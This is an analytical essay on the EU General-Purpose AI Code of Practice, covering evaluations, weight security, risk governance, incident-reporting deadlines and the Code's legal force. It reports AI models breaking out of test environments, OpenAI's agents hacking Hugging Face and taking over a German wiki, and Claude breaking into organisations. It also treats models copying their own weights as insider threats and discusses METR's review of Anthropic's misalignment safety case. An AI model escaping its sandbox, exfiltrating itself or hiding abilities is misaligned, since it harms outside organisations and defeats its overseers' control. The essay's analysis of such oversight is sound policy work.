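A measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider can meet this standard by following best practice, matching the state of the art or using something more innovative. Best practice depends on what providers accept, and the "state of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology.

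Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", so a provider cannot defend a method just by pointing out that its competitors use it too. Suppose every provider tests for harmful manipulation with a short questionnaire, and all of them regard this as the best method. The questionnaire is then best practice, but it is no longer the state of the art if university researchers have shown that long conversations reveal far more.

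Where the Code requires only appropriate measures, the provider has more freedom, but under the Code's recitals such measures will often have to match the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a quick test may be enough to show that a model cannot write working code, but showing that a strong coding model cannot attack a power grid would take a more advanced method.

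A provider that does no open-ended testing clearly breaches Measure 3.2, which requires it. A provider that tests for cyber risk only with multiple-choice questions probably breaches it too, if leading researchers give models tools and let them attack practice networks. To prove this, the AI Office could cite published research and the methods in other companies' Model Reports. The provider might answer that it could not have known about methods its rivals kept secret, which would be a fair defence unless the research was public.

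A provider that tests for only five days is harder to judge. It could argue that it was repeating a familiar automated test, and that under the Code the time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The AI Office would then have to look for signs of haste, such as unexplained refusals or unfixed bugs. If the provider could not explain why it had chosen the test, the Office would have a simpler case under Measure 10.1, which requires providers to keep track of such reasons.

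### Fixed metrics

The drafters dropped the Code's performance indicators after the second draft. Indicators would have made compliance easier to check, because a small team of officials can more easily establish whether a company used three outside evaluators than whether it used an "adequate" number. Companies would also have known in advance when they had done enough, and none could have used a vague word to justify doing less.

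A number can be easy to check and still measure the wrong thing. METR's experience with Mythos 5 shows how quickly a test can become too easy to reveal a model's limit. A required score can also become a target for training. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training made its models safer or taught them to do well on the published tests of safe behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control.

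This is a good argument against fixed scores for dangerous abilities, but a weak one against minimum standards for the process. A minimum number of outside evaluators or days of testing does not go out of date when models improve, although it may turn out to be too low. The Code already includes some such figures, like the five samples and the 30-day limit on delaying publication. It could have made 20 business days the normal minimum, with exceptions for providers that gave reasons. The AI Office can still move toward such minimums through its guidance on the Act, which signatories have agreed to follow when interpreting the chapter.

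### Comparing companies' documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the safety frameworks of 12 companies for the research organisation SaferAI. It used 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and how they govern that process. The scores were low, which the paper suggests may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. The commitments were often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would decide, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word.

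The criteria come from general risk management, so a low score does not prove a breach of the Code. The Future of Life Institute's comparison with Measure 4.1 was more direct, but some of the documents it examined are now out of date. Studies of public texts also cannot cover what a company sends only to the AI Office, and they measure what companies have written down rather than what they do. A company may test its models well despite having a vague framework, or ignore a precise one.

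### What a reader can verify in a safety case

METR was in a situation closer to the AI Office's when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, because it read more than the public version. Anthropic wrote the report under its voluntary policy rather than the Code, but like a Model Report, it sets out a detailed case that the company's risks are low. In the section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic makes eight claims. It argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that an unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

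Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions at its request. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

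Reading the argument was enough for them to see that the conclusion might be right even though the evidence for parts of it was weak. They could not tell from the document alone whether Anthropic had run its tests as described, or whether it had left out unfavourable results. The AI Office has the same problem with a Model Report, though it can ask for more samples and records.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong reason for the Code's rule that the AI Office must get the full text.

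A case that rests mainly on a model's limited capabilities may also not hold for its successor, which may be more capable. The Code therefore requires providers to state when their justification would no longer hold. For example, a provider that justified a model as safe because it could not yet carry out long projects alone would need a different justification for a successor that could.

Outsiders can learn more when they have more access. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had needed less access to find a fault in Anthropic's February report. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the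 February report did not adequately support its claim about the risk from automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

Even when an evaluator gets better access, the public may not see better evidence. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least knew what they had to take on trust.

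Cotra would like evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators. She accepts that some redactions are necessary to protect intellectual property. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the fullest evidence. This protects trade secrets, but few people outside the company can check the reasoning. If the Office lacks the staff or expertise to find a flaw in a Model Report, outside scientists will often miss it too, because they will not have seen the evidence.

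## Security, internal responsibility and incident reports

A provider that has judged a model's risks correctly can still lose control of the model later if someone steals its weights. The thief can run the model without the provider's filters and monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing requests. Commitment 6 of the Code is meant to prevent such theft. Commitments 8 and 9 cover responsibility inside the company and incident reports.

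### Which attackers a provider must plan for

Under Measure 6.1, the provider sets a Security Goal, which states the attackers its security must withstand. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". Samwald and colleagues define an attack of the second kind by the resources behind it:

- a team roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals;
- several months of work and a budget of up to €1 million;
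- major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the company.

This describes a capable criminal group. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, which can spend far more. But the Security Goal must also cover "other expected threat actors" and reflect the current and expected capabilities of the provider's models. The provider of a leading model would struggle to explain why it did not expect any state to want the weights.

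The Code's definition of insiders covers disgruntled employees and industrial spies, and also AI models that act against the company, for instance by copying their own weights out of secure storage.

### Protecting the weights

Appendix 4 lists the protections a provider needs to meet its goal. Besides ordinary security such as multi-factor authentication and regular software updates, the main ones are:

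- a register of every device and location that holds a copy of the weights, with alerts if someone copies them to a device the company does not manage;
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit, normally with at least 256-bit security, and decryption only into temporary memory;
- access only for the software and people that need it, with a check at least every six months;
- background checks on people who could reach the weights, and sandboxes (isolated computing environments) around the models;
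- frequent exercises in which a team attacks the company's own defences, and a security team that responds to alerts.

The provider should also harden the interfaces through which software reaches the weights, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 terabyte. If no more than 10 gigabytes a day can leave through an interface, a thief would need 100 days to copy the whole model that way, which gives the security team time to notice.

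A provider may replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its Model Report. It may also phase protections in as a model becomes more capable. It must protect the model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them, even if it plans an open release.

### The exemption for weaker models

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model, since a better one is available free.

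The exemption covers more closed models as open models improve. Suppose three closed models score 60, 75 and 90 on an overall measure of capability, and the best open model scores 65. Only the closed model that scores 60 is exempt. If someone then publishes an open model that scores 80, the closed model that scores 75 also becomes exempt, without having changed. An open model that scored 95 would exempt all three.

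This is mostly reasonable for theft, but a closed model could be weaker than the best open one overall and still be better at designing pathogens. The Code does not specify how to compare the two. Since signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of systemic risk, the sensible test is whether the closed model is weaker in every ability that matters for such risks.

The exemption removes the requirements for sandboxes and for checks for tampering with training data, as well as the protections against theft, because they all belong to the same Commitment. A stronger open model elsewhere is no reason for a provider to stop guarding against sabotage by its own model. The provider may still need such measures under Commitment 5, which covers safety and has no similar exemption.

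Article 55 of the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for every systemic-risk model, no matter how good the open alternatives are. A provider that relies on the exemption complies with the Code but may still have to explain why little or no protection is adequate.

### Four responsibilities

Commitment 8 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. The table shows who can hold each one in a large company under the arrangement the Code describes.

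| Responsibility | What it involves | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and limits risk | A committee of the board in its supervisory role, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product |
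| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it, including by carrying out risk assessments | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the supervisory body whether the company's risk management is adequate | A chief audit executive, head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

The people who create a risk, such as a head of research, are responsible for managing it because they decide what to build and can change it.

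The executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that may produce systemic risk. Otherwise that person would be checking their own decisions. A head of product who expects a bonus for a successful launch has a reason to accept a weak safety case, and may also overlook flaws in a plan they helped to make.

The Code presumes that a provider fulfils Measure 8.1 if it follows this whole arrangement, as appropriate for its risks. A company may organise itself differently, but must show that its responsibilities are clear and suitable. Smaller companies can use a simpler version, for example by giving oversight to a single board member.

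The Measure does not specify who can dismiss the monitoring executive, which weakens the separation. A chief risk officer whose job depends on a chief executive eager to release a model has little independence in practice. The assurance role partly makes up for this, since its holder reports to the supervisory body.

Measure 8.2 requires management to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A monitoring team without computing power, for instance, could not rerun a test whose results it doubted.

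### The Commission's reading of Commitment 8

On 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code came out, the European Commission published a report on how to interpret this Commitment. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

The report considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies two general principles of EU law: proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be interpreted so that it has practical effect. It then compares the Measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and recommends what providers should do first, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

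Reading the Code literally can give a different result from reading it by its purpose. Suppose the executive who monitors risk also leads a team that studies how to detect deception in models. The Code gives "research" as an example of work this executive must not run, so a literal reading might rule out the arrangement. But the ban covers core business that may produce systemic risk, and its purpose is to keep the executive from having an interest in a model's release. Research that only makes models safer seems compatible with that purpose. If the team also trained the company's next model, the executive would be too involved in the work to monitor it independently.

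A provider could argue that a report built around a research question is not the official guidance that signatories have agreed to follow. A provider that departs from the checklist would still be wise to record its reasons.

### Employees who raise concerns

Employees may know about a problem long before the AI Office does. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture" and gives examples of its signs, such as that staff can challenge decisions about risk, that anonymous surveys find staff are comfortable raising concerns, and that the company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.

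Another indicator is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from its models. The person must have learned the information through work for the company and have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. Samwald and colleagues define retaliation to include dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile work environment.

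The wording leaves it unclear whether the protection covers someone who goes to the press. It refers to "publishing or providing information" followed by "to competent authorities", which could apply to both verbs. Non-retaliation is also not a separate duty, since it appears only in a list of examples. A company that punished a whistleblower would find it hard to claim a healthy risk culture, but the AI Office would have to argue that the company had breached that general requirement.

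EU law provides firmer protection through the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which applies to people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Code leaves those rights intact. The Code's own indicator is wider in one respect, because it covers information about a systemic risk even if nobody has broken the law. For example, an engineer who believes that a lawful test missed a dangerous ability could rely on the indicator. The AI Office also has a confidential channel for such reports.

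### Deadlines for incident reports

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The Act requires these reports "without undue delay", and Measure 9.3 of the Code sets a deadline in days for each kind of harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
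|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft or self-copying of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be well after the incident. If an attack permanently disables a hospital's systems on 1 March and the provider learns from the police on 10 March that the attackers used its model, the report is due by 12 March. The duty to report also applies if the provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

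In the first report, the provider gives the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its role, what the provider has done or plans to do, and any steps it recommends to the authorities. It can leave gaps if it discloses them. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as earlier near misses.

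An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and limit the related systemic risks. The provider can therefore influence when the final report is due, but if it delays these measures, it has to keep sending updates.

The time limit for reporting an incident runs from when a company becomes aware of it, which favours companies that do not look hard for incidents. Measure 9.1 partly corrects this by requiring signatories to search for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research and incident databases. They must also tell users and other companies how to report incidents to them. The Code's recitals add that a company must record relevant information before an incident occurs, since it may otherwise be lost by the time it is needed.

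The recitals also state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission repeats this in connection with its reporting template, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an article by the law firm act legal. Without that assurance, a company's lawyers might advise it to delay reporting until it was sure of the facts.

The Code's second category, cybersecurity breaches, has an uncertain basis in the Act. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any others. A provider could therefore argue that it need not report a break-in that caused no serious harm. But it would have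 to explain why the Code lists cyberattacks by name and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of 11 July 2026. Hugging Face reported a security incident the following week. On Tuesday 21 July, OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relayed a claim that Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's responsibility only ten days after the attack.

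OpenAI later gave its own account at a security conference. According to the timeline based on that account in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI had finished an internal investigation and contacted Hugging Face to have some access credentials revoked. It learned only from Hugging Face's reply that its models were behind the attack.

OpenAI had signed the Code. If the five-day deadline applied, the five days began on 21 July at the latest, and the first report was due by 26 July. They may have begun earlier, because OpenAI had already found something serious enough to contact Hugging Face about. If that gave it good reason to suspect a breach, it arguably knew enough to report. The five days did not run from the attack itself, so a report after 16 July was not necessarily late.

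If OpenAI sent a first report on 26 July, updates were due by 23 August and 20 September unless it had resolved the incident by then. If it regarded the incident as resolved on 26 August, the day it published a technical report, the final report was due by 25 October.

Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The Code's reporting deadlines do not start when a company should have known about an incident. But the Code treats a "near miss", such as an escape that could have caused a serious incident but did not, as a possible reason to review the Framework and update the Model Report.

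### What the AI Office was told

Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post" and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Digital SME Alliance describing Europe's response as "silence".

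*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI informed the AI Office as well as the public. Benifei's complaint therefore applies to the Office only if the blog post came first. For Parliament and the public, the complaint points to a gap in the Code itself. Reports under Commitment 9 go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. The Commitment does not require anyone to publish them or pass them on to Parliament, so Benifei might have learned of the incident from a blog post even if OpenAI had met every deadline.

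In October, the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three organisations during testing. The Office considered the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The word "voluntarily" in that account suggests that the companies may not have accepted a legal duty to report.

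### Whether the duty covers a model under test

The argument against a duty to report rests on Article 2(8), the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the test was internal, while Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* confirms that the main model involved was for internal use only.

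But Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been released and was available in Europe, and that OpenAI therefore had a duty to report serious incidents with it. The exclusion for work before release does not cover models already released. It would make little difference if OpenAI had tested a version of Sol with fewer safeguards, because the Code generally treats such versions as the same model.

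Bastians and Herbosch also conclude that the incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be if they involve only unreleased models. The Act's exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for tests that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory. This weakens any argument that a test counts as such testing once a model attacks an outside company.

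Signatories to the Code undertake to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the recitals define as including development before release. The Code's wording therefore covers an incident in which an unreleased systemic-risk model breaks into another company's systems. A signatory could argue that it signed the Code to show compliance with the Act and did not mean to accept duties beyond it.

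The Commission may not need to settle this point. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The question would then be whether OpenAI had done enough to prevent the attack, rather than whether it reported in time. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches that far. The Commission has also asked whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU. In early December 2026 it was still assessing the companies' replies.

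### Two more OpenAI incidents

In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German programming wiki in May or June 2026 and made more than 18,000 posts. OpenAI acknowledged the incident publicly on 5 September, although it had reportedly known for weeks. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had received a formal incident report from OpenAI but did not say when the report had arrived, according to *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline.

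In a third case, known as "RubyGems", OpenAI sent no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* cites a Commission spokesperson who said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI has said that AI developers lack a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour and that it is working on one.

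A clearer threshold would help with cases like these but would not extend the rules to models that the Act excludes. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents from tests before release, through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The most demanding tests of a model's abilities usually take place before release, so a rule that applies only from release misses some of the most dangerous moments. Guidance can only explain the Act's exclusion, so a binding duty for purely experimental models would probably require new legislation.

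## What legal force a voluntary code has

Any legal force the Code has comes from the AI Act. The Code itself is not a law, and signing it does not create new legal duties. Summaries often confuse four effects of the Code, one of which no longer exists.

| Effect | What has this effect | Legal basis | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance | A code of practice that the Commission has judged adequate | Articles 53(4) and 55(2) | Available since August 2025 |
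| Presumption of conformity | A harmonised standard | Articles 53(4) and 55(2) | No standard for these duties yet |
| General validity throughout the EU | A code that the Commission approves by implementing act | Article 56(6), old version | Abolished in July 2026 |
| Weight when the Commission sets a fine | Commitments in a code of practice | Article 101 | Applies since 2 August 2026 |

An implementing act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the supervision of a committee of member-state representatives.

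### Reliance and presumption

Article 55(2) lets providers of systemic-risk models "rely on codes of practice" to show that they meet their duties. Article 53(4) does the same for the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. As reproduced in activemind.legal's *Article 55*, the next sentence of Article 55(2) grants a presumption of conformity to providers that comply with a European harmonised standard, but does not mention codes. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request.

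The difference between a harmonised standard and the Code matters when the evidence is disputed. Suppose a provider tests a model for cyber risk and releases it, and the Commission later suspects that the tests were inadequate. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard that covered such tests, the law would presume that it had met its duty, and the Commission would have to prove otherwise. If it had signed and followed the Code instead, it would have good evidence in its favour but no such presumption. The Commission could weigh that evidence against the rest and find a breach of Article 55, even if the provider had followed every Measure.

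CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity". According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, regulators likewise assume that those who follow the Code meet the Act's requirements. In the Code's objectives, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues recognise that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". This wording is often quoted in reply, but it does not rule out a presumption that the Commission can rebut, since that would not be conclusive either.

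The Act itself distinguishes more clearly between codes, which providers can use to demonstrate compliance, and standards, which grant a presumption of conformity. The distinction appears in both Article 55(2) and Recital 117 (as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117*). Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed any remaining doubt by stating that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

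According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission found in its opinion of 1 August 2025 that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, which allows signatories to rely on the Code. CADE describes the Code as non-binding and adherence to it as possible evidence of compliance.

In its *General FAQ* (2025), the European Commission promises that, for signatories, it will focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. A signatory that can show it does so will probably face few other questions. But the Commission can change this policy, and the policy would not bind the Court of Justice.

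### What Article 56 provides

Article 56 is the legal basis for the Code. Its first five paragraphs cover how codes are drawn up and what they should contain. On systemic risk, a code should deal with the types of risk, their sources, and ways to assess and manage them in proportion to their severity and probability. Participants should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done and the results, and these reporting commitments must reflect differences in company size. The Code therefore allows smaller companies to be exempted from some reports.

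Under paragraph 4, a code should set out objectives and commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". The final Code has no such indicators. According to CADE, the Commission noted their absence but found the reporting commitments adequate for now.

The Digital Omnibus changed paragraph 6. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Before then, the AI Office and the AI Board jointly assessed whether a code was adequate. Now the Commission decides this, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and must publish its assessment. The Commission and the Board must both keep monitoring whether a code achieves its objectives.

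The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act never defined that phrase. On one reading, approval would have made the code the only way to comply, even for providers that had not signed it. On a narrower reading, approval would only have confirmed that providers could rely on the code. Parliament and the Council decided that a text with such limited legal effect did not need an implementing act.

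Removing the power also resolved a doubt about the Code. Article 55(2) mentions an "approved" code, and one could argue that only an implementing act counted as approval. The Commission had endorsed the Code by an opinion, so on that argument signatories could not rely on it at all. Recital 41 of the Omnibus makes clear that a finding of adequacy is enough. (It cites Article 54(2), evidently a slip for Article 55(2).)

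Under paragraph 7, the AI Office may invite all providers to adhere to a code, and those without systemic-risk models may limit their adherence to the duties in Article 53. Paragraph 8 provides for reviewing and adapting the code, especially as standards emerge. The Commission plans a review at least every two years, so the first should come by mid-2027. Paragraph 9, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, contains the power to replace a failed code.

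### Other ways to comply

A provider that does not follow the Code or a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Act does not define these, but they could include the provider's own risk framework or an international standard that the EU has not recognised, if the provider can show that following it satisfies Articles 53 and 55.

Harmonised standards for these duties are a long way off. By the winter of 2025–26, the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies to write any. It had requested standards for high-risk AI systems much earlier, but those were so late that legislators postponed the rules the standards were meant to support.

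If a standard for general-purpose models is published, it could displace the Code, because Article 55(2) lets providers rely on codes only "until a harmonised standard is published". It makes more sense to apply this limit duty by duty, since a standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the duties it covers. If a standard covered only cybersecurity, providers could then still rely on the Safety and Security chapter for risk assessment until a standard covered that too. Read literally, however, Article 55(2) would end reliance on the whole chapter once the cybersecurity standard was published.

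The Commission can also impose common rules by implementing act, which, unlike the Code, would bind every provider. Article 56(9) allows this if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. The Code was finished in time, so only the second ground remains. The deadline applies only to finishing the code, so this ground did not expire with it, though a company might argue otherwise. CADE also notes that the 2025 opinion does not prevent the Commission from reassessing the Code. If the Commission later found that companies were following the Code without controlling their risks, it could probably replace it with binding rules.

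### Who has signed

Twenty-six companies signed in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral. The leading American developers that signed at the start are still on the list. Some of the others are small firms that may never train a systemic-risk model, so the Safety and Security chapter may never matter to them. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently.

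xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter, as reported in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Article 56 expressly allows a provider without systemic-risk models to accept only the part of a code that covers Article 53. xAI did the reverse, accepting the most demanding chapter and refusing the other two. The Commission accepts partial signatures, but a company loses the benefits of the Code for the chapters it leaves out.

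Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about the Code going beyond the Act. For instance, it requires companies to define acceptable risk and to give outside evaluators access, and Article 55 mentions neither. But refusing to sign does not give Meta more certainty about what Article 55 requires. Meta has to work that out and persuade the Commission that it complies, without an agreed text to point to.

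By August 2026, Meta had signed the separate code on labelling AI-generated content. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) took this as a sign that the company now considered the European scheme sensible. That may be true of labelling, but in September Meta was still missing from the list of signatories to the general-purpose Code.

No large Chinese developer is on that list either. The Wikipedia article names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that had not signed. If they place models on the EU market, they have the same duties as other developers that do so.

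Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. No company has to sign, but one that refuses can expect more questions. The pressure this creates depends on what the Commission can enforce against signatories and non-signatories.

### A signatory breaks a Measure that goes beyond the Act

Signatories to the Code commit to giving an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their models after release. A signatory might keep every other commitment but refuse access to all outside evaluators.

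The Commission cannot fine a company solely for breaking the Code. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* lists the four grounds for a fine: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information or giving misleading information, failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing it access to the model. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, an article by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes a description of the Code as guidance on existing obligations "without creating new ones".

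The European Commission (2025) described a signature as signalling a provider's "intent to adhere" to the code. The Commission could not enforce that signature in court as it could a contract.

The Commission would have to base its case on Article 55. It could argue that without outside scrutiny the company had not adequately assessed the risks of a model that millions of people were using. The company could answer with other evidence, such as a well-funded programme that pays people to find flaws. If that evidence was good enough, the company would not have broken the law, even though it had broken its commitment under the code.

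Breaking a commitment in the code could still affect the fine for an infringement of the AI Act. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments in codes of practice into account when it sets the amount, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Bertuzzi reported an expectation that signatories would face smaller fines, but a company that had ignored the relevant commitment would have little claim to a reduction. Its signature might even count against it. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements, and a company that had promised a safeguard in writing would find it hard to argue that it could not have known the safeguard was needed.

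In its FAQ, the Commission acknowledged that signatories might need time to put every Measure into practice, for example on cybersecurity, because the Code had only just come out. It promised to treat them as acting in good faith, but a company could hardly rely on that promise in December 2026.

### A provider refuses to sign but has equal safeguards

The Commission cannot penalise a company for refusing to sign the Code, and a company that hasn't signed may still protect its models as well as the Code requires. Recital 117 of the AI Act covers providers who "choose not to rely" on codes or standards, and the Code's own recitals recognise that other methods can achieve equal or better safety.

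The company has to prove that its measures satisfy the Act. The Commission expects it to report them and explain how they comply, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code. If the company has a government institute test its model for 15 business days, while the Code gives 20 as an example, it could show that the institute already had tests ready for that type of model and found nothing new in the last week. If it has no deadline for reporting incidents, it would need to show that its reports still reach the AI Office without undue delay.

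Under Article 55(2), the company "shall demonstrate" adequate means of compliance, so refusing to explain its safeguards could infringe the Act even if they are good. If the Commission formally requested information, ignoring the request would be a separate ground for a fine.

Companies that have not signed the Code may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models. The Commission explains that it knows less about how these companies comply. This is fair, but it makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

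The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler (2026) infers from them that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". But a company that has not signed must comply with the Act, not with the chapters. If it leaves out a Measure, it can argue that the Act does not require that Measure. The Commission would then have to show why the omission left the model's risks inadequately assessed or controlled.

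### A signatory withdraws

A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time. If one withdrew on 1 March 2027 and released a new systemic-risk model a week later, it would no longer be committed to sending the AI Office the Model Report that the Code requires. The Commission would have no legal basis for enforcing that commitment.

Article 55 still applies, so the company must assess and mitigate the new model's risks, but it now has to demonstrate this by other means. It might send the AI Office much the same document under another title. The Commission could also still fine the company for breaching the Act before it withdrew, for example by failing to report a serious incident in February.

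The safeguards a company used as a signatory would remain relevant as evidence after it left the code. If it had protected its model's weights with strict access controls for a year and then dropped them, the Commission could ask why security was still adequate. The company might have a good answer, such as a better method, but it could not easily claim that the old controls were impossible to maintain.

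Companies can also leave less visibly, by not signing an updated version of the Code. The Commission will invite signatories to sign each new version, and a company that doesn't sign avoids the new commitments. It might still be able to rely on the 2025 text, but only if the Commission still considered that text adequate.

### Whether the Code can be enforced

The argument that a voluntary code is unenforceable runs as follows:

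1. No company has to sign the Code, and signatories can leave whenever they like.
2. Breaking the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine.
3. A rule that companies can leave at will and break without a fine is unenforceable.
4. The EU therefore depends on companies' goodwill to control the risks of the most capable models.

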